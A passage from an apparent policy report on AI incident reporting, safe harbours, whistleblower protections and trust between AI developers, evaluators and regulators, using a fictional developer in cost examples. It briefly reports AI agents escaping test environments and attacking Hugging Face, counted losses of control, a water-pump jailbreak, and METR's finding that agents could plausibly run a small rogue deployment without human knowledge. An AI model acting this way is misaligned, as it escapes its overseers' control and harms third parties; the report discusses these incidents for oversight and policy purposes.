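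The best argument against safe harbours is that a company could shield itself from liability for reckless conduct by reporting it. The research group LawAI, in a commentary to which Bullock and Arnold contributed, calls limits on ordinary liability "a risky bet" while the size of AI risks is uncertain and nobody has identified robust ways to reduce them. Few laws specify how developers should test a model safely, so the threat of a lawsuit is one of the main reasons to be careful. Victims may also have no way to recover their losses except by suing.

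The aviation programme excludes deliberate acts from protection, but deliberate and inadvertent acts are harder to tell apart for AI. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face, yet California's attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". A rule that protected everything the developer didn't intend would also protect careless testing. But if an official decided afterwards what counted as inadvertent, developers couldn't rely on the protection when choosing whether to report.

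Protecting reports can also hide facts from the people they affect. The hospital's patients may want to know who has their records, and other developers may be running the same faulty test. A company might put a damaging memo into its report and then claim that nobody could use it in court. The 2022 cyber act prevents this by protecting only documents that the company created for the report. It also requires the government to share warnings about threats without naming the victim, and the same approach could alert other developers to a faulty test.

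Officials also need the power to act on a continuing danger. If Larch reports a jailbreak that could shut down a city's waterworks, the report is of little use to a regulator that can't ask for a pause. Legislators could bar fines and lawsuits based on a report while still allowing temporary safety measures. But developers could still face orders like the one against Fable 5, which was formally a security measure and not a penalty.

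### Three designs tested on the hospital break-in

Suppose the $25 million that disclosure would cost Larch is made up of a $10 million fine, $12 million in compensation to the hospital and its patients, and $3 million in lost sales once the news is public. If Larch stays silent and is discovered, it loses that $25 million plus the same $40 million penalty for concealment as before. The chance of discovery is still 30%, so silence costs Larch an average of 0.30 × $65 million, or $19.5 million.

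A safe harbour may also affect how carefully Larch tests. Suppose its cheapest test environment carries a 50% risk of such a break-in, and a secure one that removes the risk costs $4 million more. Larch pays for the secure one only if it expects to save more than that. Without a safe harbour, a break-in would cost Larch $19.5 million, so the expected loss from using the cheapest environment is $9.75 million and Larch pays for the secure one.

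| Design | Cost of reporting | Does Larch report? | Expected cost of the cheap environment | Does Larch pay for security? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | $25m | No | $9.75m | Yes |
| Full immunity | $3m | Yes | $1.5m | No |
| Fine cut to $2m for a report within 72 hours | $17m | Yes | $8.5m | Yes |
| Confidentiality, hospital told | $22m | No | $9.75m | Yes |
| Confidentiality, hospital not told | $10m | Yes | $5m | Yes |

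Full immunity leads Larch to report, but it also makes the break-in more likely, because Larch no longer gains by paying for the secure environment. If the break-in happens, the hospital and its patients bear their $12 million of losses themselves.

If the regulator offers confidentiality without leniency but still tells the hospital, Larch avoids only the lost sales, which isn't enough to make it report. If the regulator also keeps the report from the hospital, Larch does report, but only because the people it harmed don't know they have a claim.

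The reduced penalty works best on these figures, since Larch reports, pays its victims and still has a reason to be careful. But the margin is small. If the chance of discovery were 25%, silence would cost an expected $16.25 million and Larch would choose it. The 72-hour limit could also discourage reporting. If engineers needed four days to confirm that the agent was theirs, Larch would miss the discount and stay silent. A regulator could avoid this by accepting a brief notice within 72 hours and a full account later, much as the export-control bureau does.

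The discount would also fail if other authorities could undo it. If there is a 50% chance that a state attorney general will use the report to seek the $8 million that the regulator gave up, the average cost of reporting rises to $21 million and Larch does not report. Congress could prevent this by extending the 2022 act's bar on state enforcement to AI incidents. California could still have sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under such a rule, because the attack was already public. But the state could not have used OpenAI's figure of 80 losses of control against the company if OpenAI had disclosed it only in a protected report.

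## Legal protection and incentives for employees who report

A safe harbour protects a company that reports its own incident, but not an engineer who reports it without the company's permission and needs protection from the company itself. Companies also consider the chance that an employee will report when they decide whether to disclose. In the hospital example, a one-in-four chance was enough to make disclosure the cheaper choice for Larch.

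Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but many of the dangers that worry employees at AI companies involve no lawbreaking. Suppose an OpenAI engineer had noticed in June 2026 that the company's hacking tests ran in an environment that agents could escape from, and had warned a government agency. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) discusses a similar case and concludes that it is unclear whether the engineer would be protected. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but only when government employees give them. Federal laws for private-sector workers mostly cover reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. Most state laws cover only reports of violations, and New York's is the main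 exception.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo was leaving OpenAI in 2024, he had to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement or lose nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. Such an agreement can stop a former employee from making even criticisms based on public facts, whereas an ordinary confidentiality agreement covers a company's secrets. Kokotajlo refused to sign. OpenAI backed down after journalists reported on the agreements, but Sayidali and colleagues point out that the law had given him little protection.

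That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter known as "A Right to Warn". According to Sayidali and colleagues, they objected that sweeping confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking up and that ordinary whistleblower law did not cover risks that were still legal. They asked AI companies to:

- stop using agreements that bar criticism about risks, and stop taking away earned equity in retaliation for it
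- set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body
- let staff discuss risks in public as long as they protect trade secrets
- refrain from retaliating against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

The same year, Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the company's agreements, according to Grassley's office. Grassley later introduced the federal bill described below.

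### What SB 53 gives employees

California's SB 53 protects a smaller group, "covered employees", more broadly than other employees. Covered employees are those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" (definition reproduced by FindLaw), and they are protected when they report a danger even if the company has broken no law. Other employees are protected only when they report a violation, which, since SB 53 took effect, can be a violation of SB 53 itself.

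It is unclear who counts as a covered employee under SB 53. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that a court could include anyone who works on information security, because the theft of a model's weights can be a critical safety incident. A stricter court could include only the safety team, or only those members who work on catastrophic risks. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls the definition unprecedented and criticises the law for lacking a proper time limit on claims.

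A covered employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk has created a "specific and substantial danger" to the public. The act's threshold for such a risk (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage) applies here too, so an engineer who thinks a model could kill 40 people has no protection under this heading. LawAI adds that cyberattacks count only if the model carries them out without meaningful human oversight. The jailbreak in the first Larch example, which got a model to write code for shutting down a city's water pumps, would not qualify however many people it endangered, because a person would be directing the attack.

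Reporting a violation is often easier because the employee doesn't have to estimate how many people might die. She needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company hid a critical safety incident, misled the public about catastrophic risks, published an incomplete transparency report or ignored its own safety framework. For example, the Midas Project could not determine whether OpenAI had assessed GPT-6 Astra for loss of control. An OpenAI employee who knew could tell the attorney general, who could then settle the question.

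According to FindLaw's copy of the main provisions, a covered employee may report a danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem. The list doesn't include journalists or the Office of Emergency Services, even though companies send their incident reports to that office. An employee who reports a violation has more choice, because California's general whistleblower law covers reports to any government agency.

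Large developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can raise concerns anonymously. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and share the reports with its officers and directors quarterly, leaving out any director accused in a report. LawAI points out that an employee can use the channel if she acts in good faith, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause. If she reports a sincere but poorly founded worry, and her manager works out who she is and retaliates, she may have no claim.

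The burden of proof favours an employee who sues for retaliation. For example, if Larch, the fictional developer, fires a safety researcher a month after she reports to the attorney general and says it did so because her work was poor, she has to show that her report was probably a contributing factor. Larch then has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired her anyway. If the judge thinks there is a 60% chance that it would have, Larch loses, even though 60% would meet the usual standard in a civil case.

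An employee who sues can ask the judge for an order protecting her while the case continues. The judge must consider whether refusing would discourage other employees from using their rights, and the company can't suspend the order by appealing. If she wins, the company may have to pay her legal fees as well as damages.

The state's own penalty for retaliation is much smaller. LawAI puts it at up to $10,000 per violation, which is about ten minutes' revenue for a company that barely qualifies as a large developer.

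The largest gap is that SB 53 covers employees but not contractors, whom AI companies often hire to attack their models in search of weaknesses. Early drafts covered both, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

### The European directive and the AI Act

The European Union adopted its whistleblower directive in 2019, and each member state implements it through its own law. It covers almost anyone who learns of a breach through work, including self-employed contractors, shareholders, unpaid trainees and the staff of a company's suppliers. It also protects relatives and colleagues who might suffer retaliation. SB 53 has no similar protection for families, which LawAI regrets because both partners in a couple often work in AI in the San Francisco area.

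Since August 2026, Article 87 of the EU AI Act has applied the EU Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The person reporting must have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. She can report to her company or directly to the authorities, and the EU AI Office has run an anonymous online tool for such reports since November 2025. If she then loses her job or contract, the authorities presume that the company retaliated, and the company has to prove that it had a good reason.

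The directive also protects employees who go to the press if the authorities have failed to act in time, usually within three months, or if the employees reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. This comes close to meeting the last request in the "Right to Warn" letter. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill grants that request.

But the directive covers only breaches of EU law, including conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule. It has no separate category for dangers, so its value to AI workers depends on what the AI Act requires. The Act requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks from the most capable models, and a company that ignores a serious danger from one of these models may be in breach for that reason alone. With a less capable model, ignoring the same danger might break no rule.

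### The federal bill

Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would cover current and former employees and independent contractors anywhere in the country. They could report three things:

- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire advanced AI technology
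- a violation of federal law related to AI
- a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security

Employees could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, Congress or their own managers. A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department and could go to a federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back with double the back pay she was owed, plus damages and legal costs. Her employer could not make her give up these rights by contract or force the dispute into private arbitration.

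The bill's danger category is much wider than California's because it sets no minimum number of deaths. But the phrase "failure to appropriately respond" could undo part of that benefit. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) argue in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that a worker would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, which no comparable law requires. A company could also defend itself by pointing to almost any step it had taken. Gitau and colleagues support the bill but want Congress to delete the phrase.

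They also point out that the bill does not cover violations of state law, even though most AI safety rules in the United States are state rules. A worker who reported a breach of SB 53 would have federal protection only if the same facts also showed a federal violation or an unaddressed danger.

In June 2026 Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, offered a nearly identical version of Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Great American AI Act, a broader House draft, also includes whistleblower protections. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a release from Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups had urged the Senate's health and labour committee, which has jurisdiction over his bill, to support it.

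In late September, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). This procedure skips debate and a recorded vote, but a single senator can stop the bill by objecting. A week or two earlier, Senator Rand Paul had blocked a bill requiring an emergency "kill switch" in advanced models by objecting, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Grassley's attempt also failed, and his bill was still pending in November. A failed request for unanimous consent is a poor measure of how many senators would vote for the bill.

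If the bill doesn't pass by early January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. Democrats will then control both chambers, with 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. That is four short of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate, but the bill already has Republican sponsors. President Trump would still have to sign it, or two-thirds of each chamber would have to override his veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists many other AI bills that will compete for Congress's time. It also reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and has since won a House seat, wants federal protection for AI whistleblowers.

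A broader federal AI law could also weaken California's protections. Saxena reports that the original plan for the FRONTIER Act would have replaced state frontier-safety laws with federal rules. Representative Lori Trahan's newer version would override only state laws that are less strict, according to Lau and colleagues. If a federal law replaced SB 53's reporting duties without protecting employees, those employees could lose their right to report breaches of those duties.

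### A contractor and a missing test

Suppose Larch hires Mara, a self-employed specialist, for six months to test whether its new model could help a novice make a nerve agent. The model does better than Larch's safety framework allows. Larch's published transparency report doesn't mention the test, and Mara believes somebody left it out on purpose. She tells her manager and then the government, and Larch ends her contract.

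Mara probably has no protection under SB 53 because she isn't a Larch employee. The missing test may well be a violation, and any Larch employee could safely report it. LawAI thinks that a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract could argue in court that she is effectively an employee. But Mara would have to risk reporting before she knew whether a court would accept that argument.

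If Mara worked in Europe, the directive would cover her as a contractor, and it treats ending a contract early as retaliation. She would need reasonable grounds to believe that Larch had breached the AI Act. Her case would be fairly clear if Larch had also omitted the test from the documents it must give the AI Office, but much weaker if Larch had omitted it only from a blog post.

The federal bill would also cover Mara, but it might not protect her report. Leaving the test out breaks a state rule, so to be protected she would have to point to a federal violation, such as deceiving customers, or argue that Larch had failed to respond to the danger. Larch could reply that it had added a new safeguard after seeing her results. She might lose if a judge thought the safeguard was an appropriate response, even if Larch had hidden the test.

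The result changes again if Mara works for an outside testing firm. Gitau and colleagues warn that the federal bill would not protect such evaluators from the developer, because they have no employment contract with it. The bill could stop Mara's firm from firing her for going to a regulator, but it could not stop Larch, the developer, from dropping the firm.

| Who reports the missing test | SB 53 | EU directive, for work in the EU | Federal bill, if it passes |
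|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher employed by Larch | Protected | Protected if the omission breaches the AI Act | Protected if there is a federal violation or an unaddressed danger |
| Mara, as Larch's own contractor | Probably unprotected | Same as the researcher | Same as the researcher |
| Mara, as an employee of a testing firm | Unprotected against Larch | Same as the researcher | Unprotected against Larch |

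### New York's call for tips

In 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, asked people who knew of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to submit confidential complaints through a secure website. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, she said the laws she could use include New York's data-security law, the federal law against computer hacking and, from January 2027, the RAISE Act.

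An engineer who reports a safety concern would be better protected in New York than in California. LawAI notes that New York's general whistleblower law protects contractors as well as employees, and covers reports of dangers to public health and safety as well as violations of the law. An engineer there could therefore report a legal but dangerous practice to an office that has asked for such reports.

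Because the office that receives these tips also brings lawsuits, a tip is more likely to lead to action than one sent to an office without enforcement powers. It can also have more serious consequences for the company and any colleague it names. The law firm advises companies to expect investigations, check their internal reporting channels and train managers not to retaliate. If they do, James's invitation may improve internal reporting even at companies she never receives a tip about.

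### Company policies and a disputed dismissal

Some developers have also made their own promises to employees who raise concerns. OpenAI published a "Raising Concerns Policy" in October 2024, a few months after the dispute over its exit agreements. It bans retaliation, offers an anonymous hotline and recognises employees' right to go to government agencies. The same month, Anthropic promised in its scaling policy to give staff an anonymous way to report breaches of that policy and not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop people from raising safety concerns.

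Company whistleblowing policies can cover concerns that the law doesn't, so an employee could use a hotline to report a danger to 40 people or simply a bad decision. But Cortese, Hong and Lin (2025), in *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers*, doubt that voluntary promises are enough because nobody can enforce them. The company also investigates complaints against itself, so employees who distrust its leaders have little reason to trust the hotline.

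It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a company fired an employee for raising concerns. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. Sayidali and colleagues, citing the Wall Street Journal, report that the company said her departure was unrelated to these concerns. It accused her of "sexual discrimination against a male employee", which she denies.

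The timing fits retaliation, but also a genuine complaint that happened to arrive in the same weeks. A court could compare the dates of the complaint and her objections and check how OpenAI had treated other staff accused of similar conduct, but the public can't do either.

SB 53 might not have protected her even if she was right, because a child safety concern is hard to present as a risk of a single incident that harms more than 50 people in one of the ways the statute lists. She would have had a better claim under California's general law if she had reasonable cause to believe that the launch was illegal and had told a manager so. The federal bill also protects internal warnings, so its danger category might have covered her.

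Gitau and colleagues want the bill to presume retaliation whenever a company acts against an employee within 90 days of her report. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to explain the dismissal first in this case, but it could still have won by proving that the discrimination took place.

### What an employee stands to lose

Equity is often the largest sum an employee could lose by reporting, and the law is unclear about it. Suppose an engineer at Larch earns $300,000 a year and is due to receive shares worth $1.2 million over the next two years. Larch fires her for reporting, and she wins her case two years later without having found other work. She has lost $1.8 million in salary and shares. Under the federal bill, double back pay would give her $1.2 million if the court counted only her salary, and $3.6 million if it also counted the shares. Gitau and colleagues say that courts have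 not settled how to treat shares an employee has yet to earn, and they want the bill to include them.

She might also lose the case. If her chance of winning is 50%, the larger award is worth $1.8 million on average, which just covers what she gave up. The smaller one is worth $600,000, a third of that amount.

Equity discourages reporting even when nobody retaliates. An employee with $2 million in shares loses $100,000 if an enforcement action lowers the share price by 5%. The effect is probably strongest shortly before a company goes public, when many employees are waiting to sell for the first time.

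Reporting may hurt an employee's career even after a court case ends. If a researcher wins her job back, her colleagues may still stop inviting her to meetings. If she leaves, she may struggle to find similar work, because only a few companies train frontier models and their managers often know one another. The federal bill would ban blacklisting, but a rejected applicant would find it hard to prove because she may never learn why a competitor turned her down.

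Foreign staff may also lose the right to stay in the country. A worker on an H-1B, a common American visa for skilled staff, usually has at most 60 days after losing her job to find a new sponsor, change her status or leave, and a lawsuit takes far longer. The federal bill doesn't mention threats to a worker's immigration status. Gitau and colleagues want it to cover them and to let judges order relief before a case ends, as SB 53 does.

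Confidentiality agreements can silence people even when no court would enforce them. An engineer who has signed a broad agreement may not know that she can still legally talk to a regulator, and she may be afraid to ask the company's lawyers. SB 53 bans contracts that prevent protected disclosures and requires companies to tell covered employees about their rights. The federal bill would stop a company from using an agreement to take away an employee's protection after she had reported. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to also ban agreements that discourage reporting, as a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule already does for reports to that agency.

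Finally, a report may stop colleagues' work, as Anthropic's foreign engineers found in June. An employee who finds a flaw her team could fix in a week may reasonably worry that officials would respond to her report by stopping work in a similar way. She has less reason to worry if she can report to a body that will check the flaw before anyone restricts the model.

### Conscience and rewards

Some people report despite all this because they think it is right. Kokotajlo risked his equity with no promise of getting it back. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the AI industry and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly. His colleague Evan Hubinger publicly said Coxon was "correct". According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026), more lawmakers responded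 to these warnings than to earlier ones from AI staff.

Coxon and Hubinger warned about the direction of the industry, which carries less legal risk than revealing a particular test result, because the result is probably confidential. Their example shows that some AI researchers will criticise their employers openly, but it is weaker evidence that researchers would disclose internal records.

Employees are also more likely to act on conscience when they expect a report to achieve something. In 2024 a Microsoft engineer told the FTC and Microsoft's board that the company's image generator was producing violent pictures alongside images of children. Cortese and colleagues write that Microsoft allegedly kept marketing the product without significant changes. Another employee who saw this might decide that reporting wasn't worth the trouble.

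In some fields, a whistleblower can also earn money. The SEC pays 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects when a tip leads to more than $1 million in sanctions. Under the False Claims Act, a person can sue on the government's behalf for fraud against it and usually receives 15% to 25% of the money recovered if the government joins the case.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act includes no reward, but The Legal 500 notes that the False Claims Act could apply to some AI cases. Suppose Larch sold a model to the Pentagon and falsely certified that it had passed a safety test. If an employee sued, and the government joined the suit and recovered $30 million, the employee could receive $4.5 million to $7.5 million. If Larch had instead omitted the same test from a public report and sold nothing to the government, she would receive nothing under the False Claims Act, although the danger might be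 just as great.

Adding a reward to SB 53 would do little to offset the money employees risk by reporting, because the law's fines are too small. Even a 30% share of the maximum $1 million penalty would be $300,000, less than a sixth of the equity Kokotajlo risked. Lawmakers who wanted to compensate AI employees through rewards would have to raise the fines or fund the rewards from another source.

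### Who exposes fraud

Evidence from corporate fraud suggests that employees find much of what official monitors miss. Cortese and colleagues cite a 2007 report from the National Whistleblower Center, which credited whistleblowers with detecting 43% of fraud in private corporations and professional auditors with 19%. The centre campaigns for whistleblowers, so it has an interest in reporting a high figure.

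*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) found a lower share in its study of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. The two sets of figures cover different companies and kinds of fraud, but employees exposed a larger share than auditors in both.

The same study offers some evidence on rewards. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills and whistleblowers can therefore often sue under the False Claims Act, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Money may explain much of that gap, but false medical bills may also be easier for an employee to recognise and document than false accounts. The study also found that in 82% of cases where an employee came forward under their own name, the employee said they had been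 fired, had resigned under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly.

Evidence from the False Claims Act suggests that rewards do not mostly attract worthless claims. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) compares cases before and after court rulings that made rewards easier to win. Where the rulings favoured whistleblowers, people filed more lawsuits, and the government investigated for longer and joined a larger share of them. If the extra lawsuits were baseless, one would expect shorter investigations and a smaller share joined.

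These results about fraud are hard to apply to AI safety. An auditor can usually establish afterwards whether a company invented its sales, but nobody may ever know whether a model that failed a test would have caused a disaster. It would therefore be difficult to reward people fairly for warning of one.

### Objections to stronger protection

Employees can be wrong, and some have selfish reasons to report. The laws protect a mistaken report if the employee had reasonable grounds for it, because few people would report if they could be fired for an honest mistake. But an employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work could file a report first and then call her dismissal retaliation. The 90-day presumption that Gitau and colleagues propose would make that tactic more attractive. SB 53 limits the tactic by letting a company discipline or dismiss an employee for unrelated conduct even while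 a court order protects her.

Bad reports also take up officials' time. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year, and more than half came from just two people. An AI office would get far fewer, but checking each one might require an expert to reproduce a test. LawAI says that California's attorney general and its Office of Emergency Services need access to such experts, and that it is unclear what either office could do about a danger if no law has been broken.

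A report may also spread dangerous information. Mara's records of the nerve-agent test might contain the model's most useful answers, and a state complaints website may not be a safe place for them. She could avoid most of this risk by reporting only the test's date, its score and that Larch left the test out. An official with the right security could then ask Larch for the rest. SB 53's limited list of recipients reduces the risk of leaks, but it leaves an employee without protection if those recipients do nothing and she turns to a journalist.

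Stronger whistleblower protection could make people more guarded inside the company. If a manager thinks that any doubt she expresses may be reported to the attorney general, she may show test results to fewer people. That would leave fewer possible whistleblowers and fewer engineers who could notice a mistake.

Some evidence suggests that internal reporting benefits companies. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, found that American firms whose employees used internal hotlines more often later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller settlements. The hotlines may have helped managers fix problems early, or well-run firms may just be better at both encouraging reports and avoiding lawsuits.

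SB 53 also gives companies a reason to be more open with their staff. An employee who thinks the company has hidden a critical safety incident may go to the attorney general, so LawAI expects developers to tell employees when they have already reported one. Engineers who can read the company's report can also point out errors in it.

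## Whether companies, evaluators and agencies can trust each other

A whistleblower has to decide whether officials will handle her information properly. Companies face the same decision whenever they show an unreleased model to a tester, a business partner or a government. Trust here means a reasoned expectation about how the recipient will use the information, and it has three parts:

- *Competence*: the recipient can understand the information and keep it secure.
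- *Impartiality*: the recipient would judge it the same way whichever company it concerned.
- *Restraint*: the recipient will use it only for the purpose for which the company shared it.

These can come apart. An expert and fair-minded testing centre may still pass a developer's candid notes to an agency that sues over them.

### The government's testing centre

CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has lost two directors this year. The White House asked the first, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign in April, days after he started. Some officials thought this was because of the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. His replacement resigned after a few months. The head of the centre's parent institute was still filling in as director when Associated Press' *Staff at U.S.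 Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) appeared on 8 November.

In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out Trump's executive order on testing. Five months later, the centre had still not resumed publication. The Associated Press also reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials who spoke anonymously, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre.

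Supporters argue that closer ties could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Closer ties could also save time in an emergency. If the centre found that a model could shut down a power grid, White House staff could bring several departments together within hours, which a small office at Commerce couldn't easily do.

Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. A developer on bad terms with the administration might fear that officials would exaggerate what the testers found. Outsiders would struggle to detect either bias without published assessments.

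Closer ties could also make it riskier for developers to cooperate. The centre's files show what models can do with few or no safeguards. If the results go straight to officials who can order a shutdown, an odd result could cause trouble for the developer before anybody has checked it. The developer may then share the model later or give the testers a more limited version. Hindustan Times cites analysts who think companies could change their release plans if they expect national-security officials to delay them. The White House might therefore get the centre's findings sooner but find them less useful.

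The centre has always been close to enforcement because it shares a department with the export-control bureau. But OpenAI has asked the government to give the centre more resources and responsibilities, which suggests that the company trusts it more than it trusts the security agencies that might take over its work. OpenAI may also prefer a small tester with no powers to a larger, more powerful one.

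Developers have another reason to doubt that officials will show restraint. According to Inc. Russia, an FTC official told the Wall Street Journal that the need for the agency's inquiry became clear over the summer. The agency had noticed AI executives' statements, some of them private, that their technology could destroy humanity. It is unclear who heard the private statements or how the FTC learned of them. If the executives made them to officials, their warnings helped start an investigation of their own companies.

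### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic has particular reason to question the government's impartiality, because it was already in court over the Pentagon's supply-chain-risk label when the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5. According to Nolan, the company had refused the Pentagon's contract terms because it was worried about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

David Sacks, the White House adviser who defended the order, denied that the dispute had anything to do with it. He said the administration had acted reluctantly and hoped Fable 5 would return to general release soon.

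Some of the evidence fits his denial. The government lifted the controls after 18 days, and the commitments Anthropic published in return dealt with safety and security, not military use. An official told Axios that no other model on the market was more capable than Mythos, which would explain why the order applied only to Anthropic.

But Sacks had repeatedly clashed with Anthropic and accused it of spreading fear about AI to win favourable rules. The government hasn't published the evidence behind the order, so outsiders can't judge whether the flaw alone would have justified it. Several officials took part in the decision, and they may have had different motives.

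Other developers may become more cautious even if the denial is true. Suppose Larch, the fictional developer, is negotiating a contract with the Pentagon when it finds a jailbreak in its model. If Larch can't rule out that officials would use a safety report as leverage, it has a reason to sign the contract before reporting the jailbreak.

### METR and the FTC

METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, depends on developers' willingness to give it access. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR could also see the models' raw chains of thought, the working text that a model produces before it answers. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which non-public evidence appeared in the public report,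 but METR says they had no editorial control.

METR concluded in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. Outsiders could hardly have established either point without the companies' cooperation.

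METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack also depended on access. Two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that METR did the work without payment.

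To protect what developers show it, METR uses six levels of confidentiality and gives each unreleased model an animal codename (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026). Only researchers evaluating that model can see its output. METR still had two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key to public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either case, and treated both as near-misses.

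METR accepts no money from AI companies, though it makes heavy use of free access to their models. It also has ties to two government bodies: it lists Britain's AI Security Institute among its funders and has a contract to advise the EU AI Office on methods for assessing loss of control. There is no sign that METR passes company secrets to either body, but a developer could reasonably ask for a written assurance that it does not.

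METR's precautions guard against leaks but can't stop a legal demand. On 30 September a senior FTC official said the agency planned to demand information and testimony from Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The article included no response from METR.

METR's status in the FTC inquiry is unclear. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) describes it as under investigation along with the developers. Inc. Russia, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the FTC is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI and would also ask METR for information. METR seems more likely to be a witness, because the FTC is examining whether companies misled consumers and METR has no consumer product.

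The FTC sent its first demands to Anthropic and OpenAI in mid-October. CBS News reported that third parties would receive demands later, and Infobae still described those as a future step in late October. A ten-year resolution that the FTC had already approved for AI investigations makes it easier for staff to prepare demands, but the commissioners still decide when to issue them.

### What a demand does to voluntary access

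The FTC has good reason to want METR's evidence. Its chairman has said that reviews of the logs showed agents following instructions, and METR is one of the few outside bodies that have studied such logs. Without METR's evidence, the agency would depend more on the companies it is investigating.

An agency can already demand a developer's records, so METR's files would mainly add material the developer doesn't hold. That could include a researcher's note that the company's engineers seemed surprised by a result, or comparisons between developers. A broadly worded demand about OpenAI might also cover what METR had learned about Google or Meta.

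The larger effect may be to discourage future evaluations. Suppose Larch expects an outside evaluation to be worth $5 million in faults found and customers reassured, but there is a 20% chance that the evaluators will write something that would cost Larch $40 million if the FTC obtained it. If Larch thinks the FTC has a 50% chance of obtaining the files, the expected cost is 0.2 × 0.5 × $40 million, or $4 million, so Larch invites the evaluators in. If Larch puts that chance at 75%, the expected cost is $6 million and it keeps them out.

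A government could get Larch to accept the evaluation by making refusal costly. If regulators treated a refusal as a sign of careless testing, and this cost Larch $2 million, Larch would do better to accept, even at the higher risk.

Evaluators could also work at the developer's offices and take few documents away. They would then have less to hand over, but would find it harder to defend their conclusions if the developer disputed them. The FTC could still require them to testify.

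### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outsiders longer-term access. In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer but belong to an outside organisation. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator who stays for months could see whether managers keep their safety promises when a launch is running late, which is hard to judge in six days.

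The two pledges seem to leave open what these evaluators may tell the government. If they may report only to the company, they can't warn anyone else when executives ignore a danger. But if they can call an official at any time, engineers might stop speaking freely around them. Anthropic's draft bill suggests a compromise in which evaluators would have to notify the Commerce Department of an imminent grave risk but not of lesser problems.

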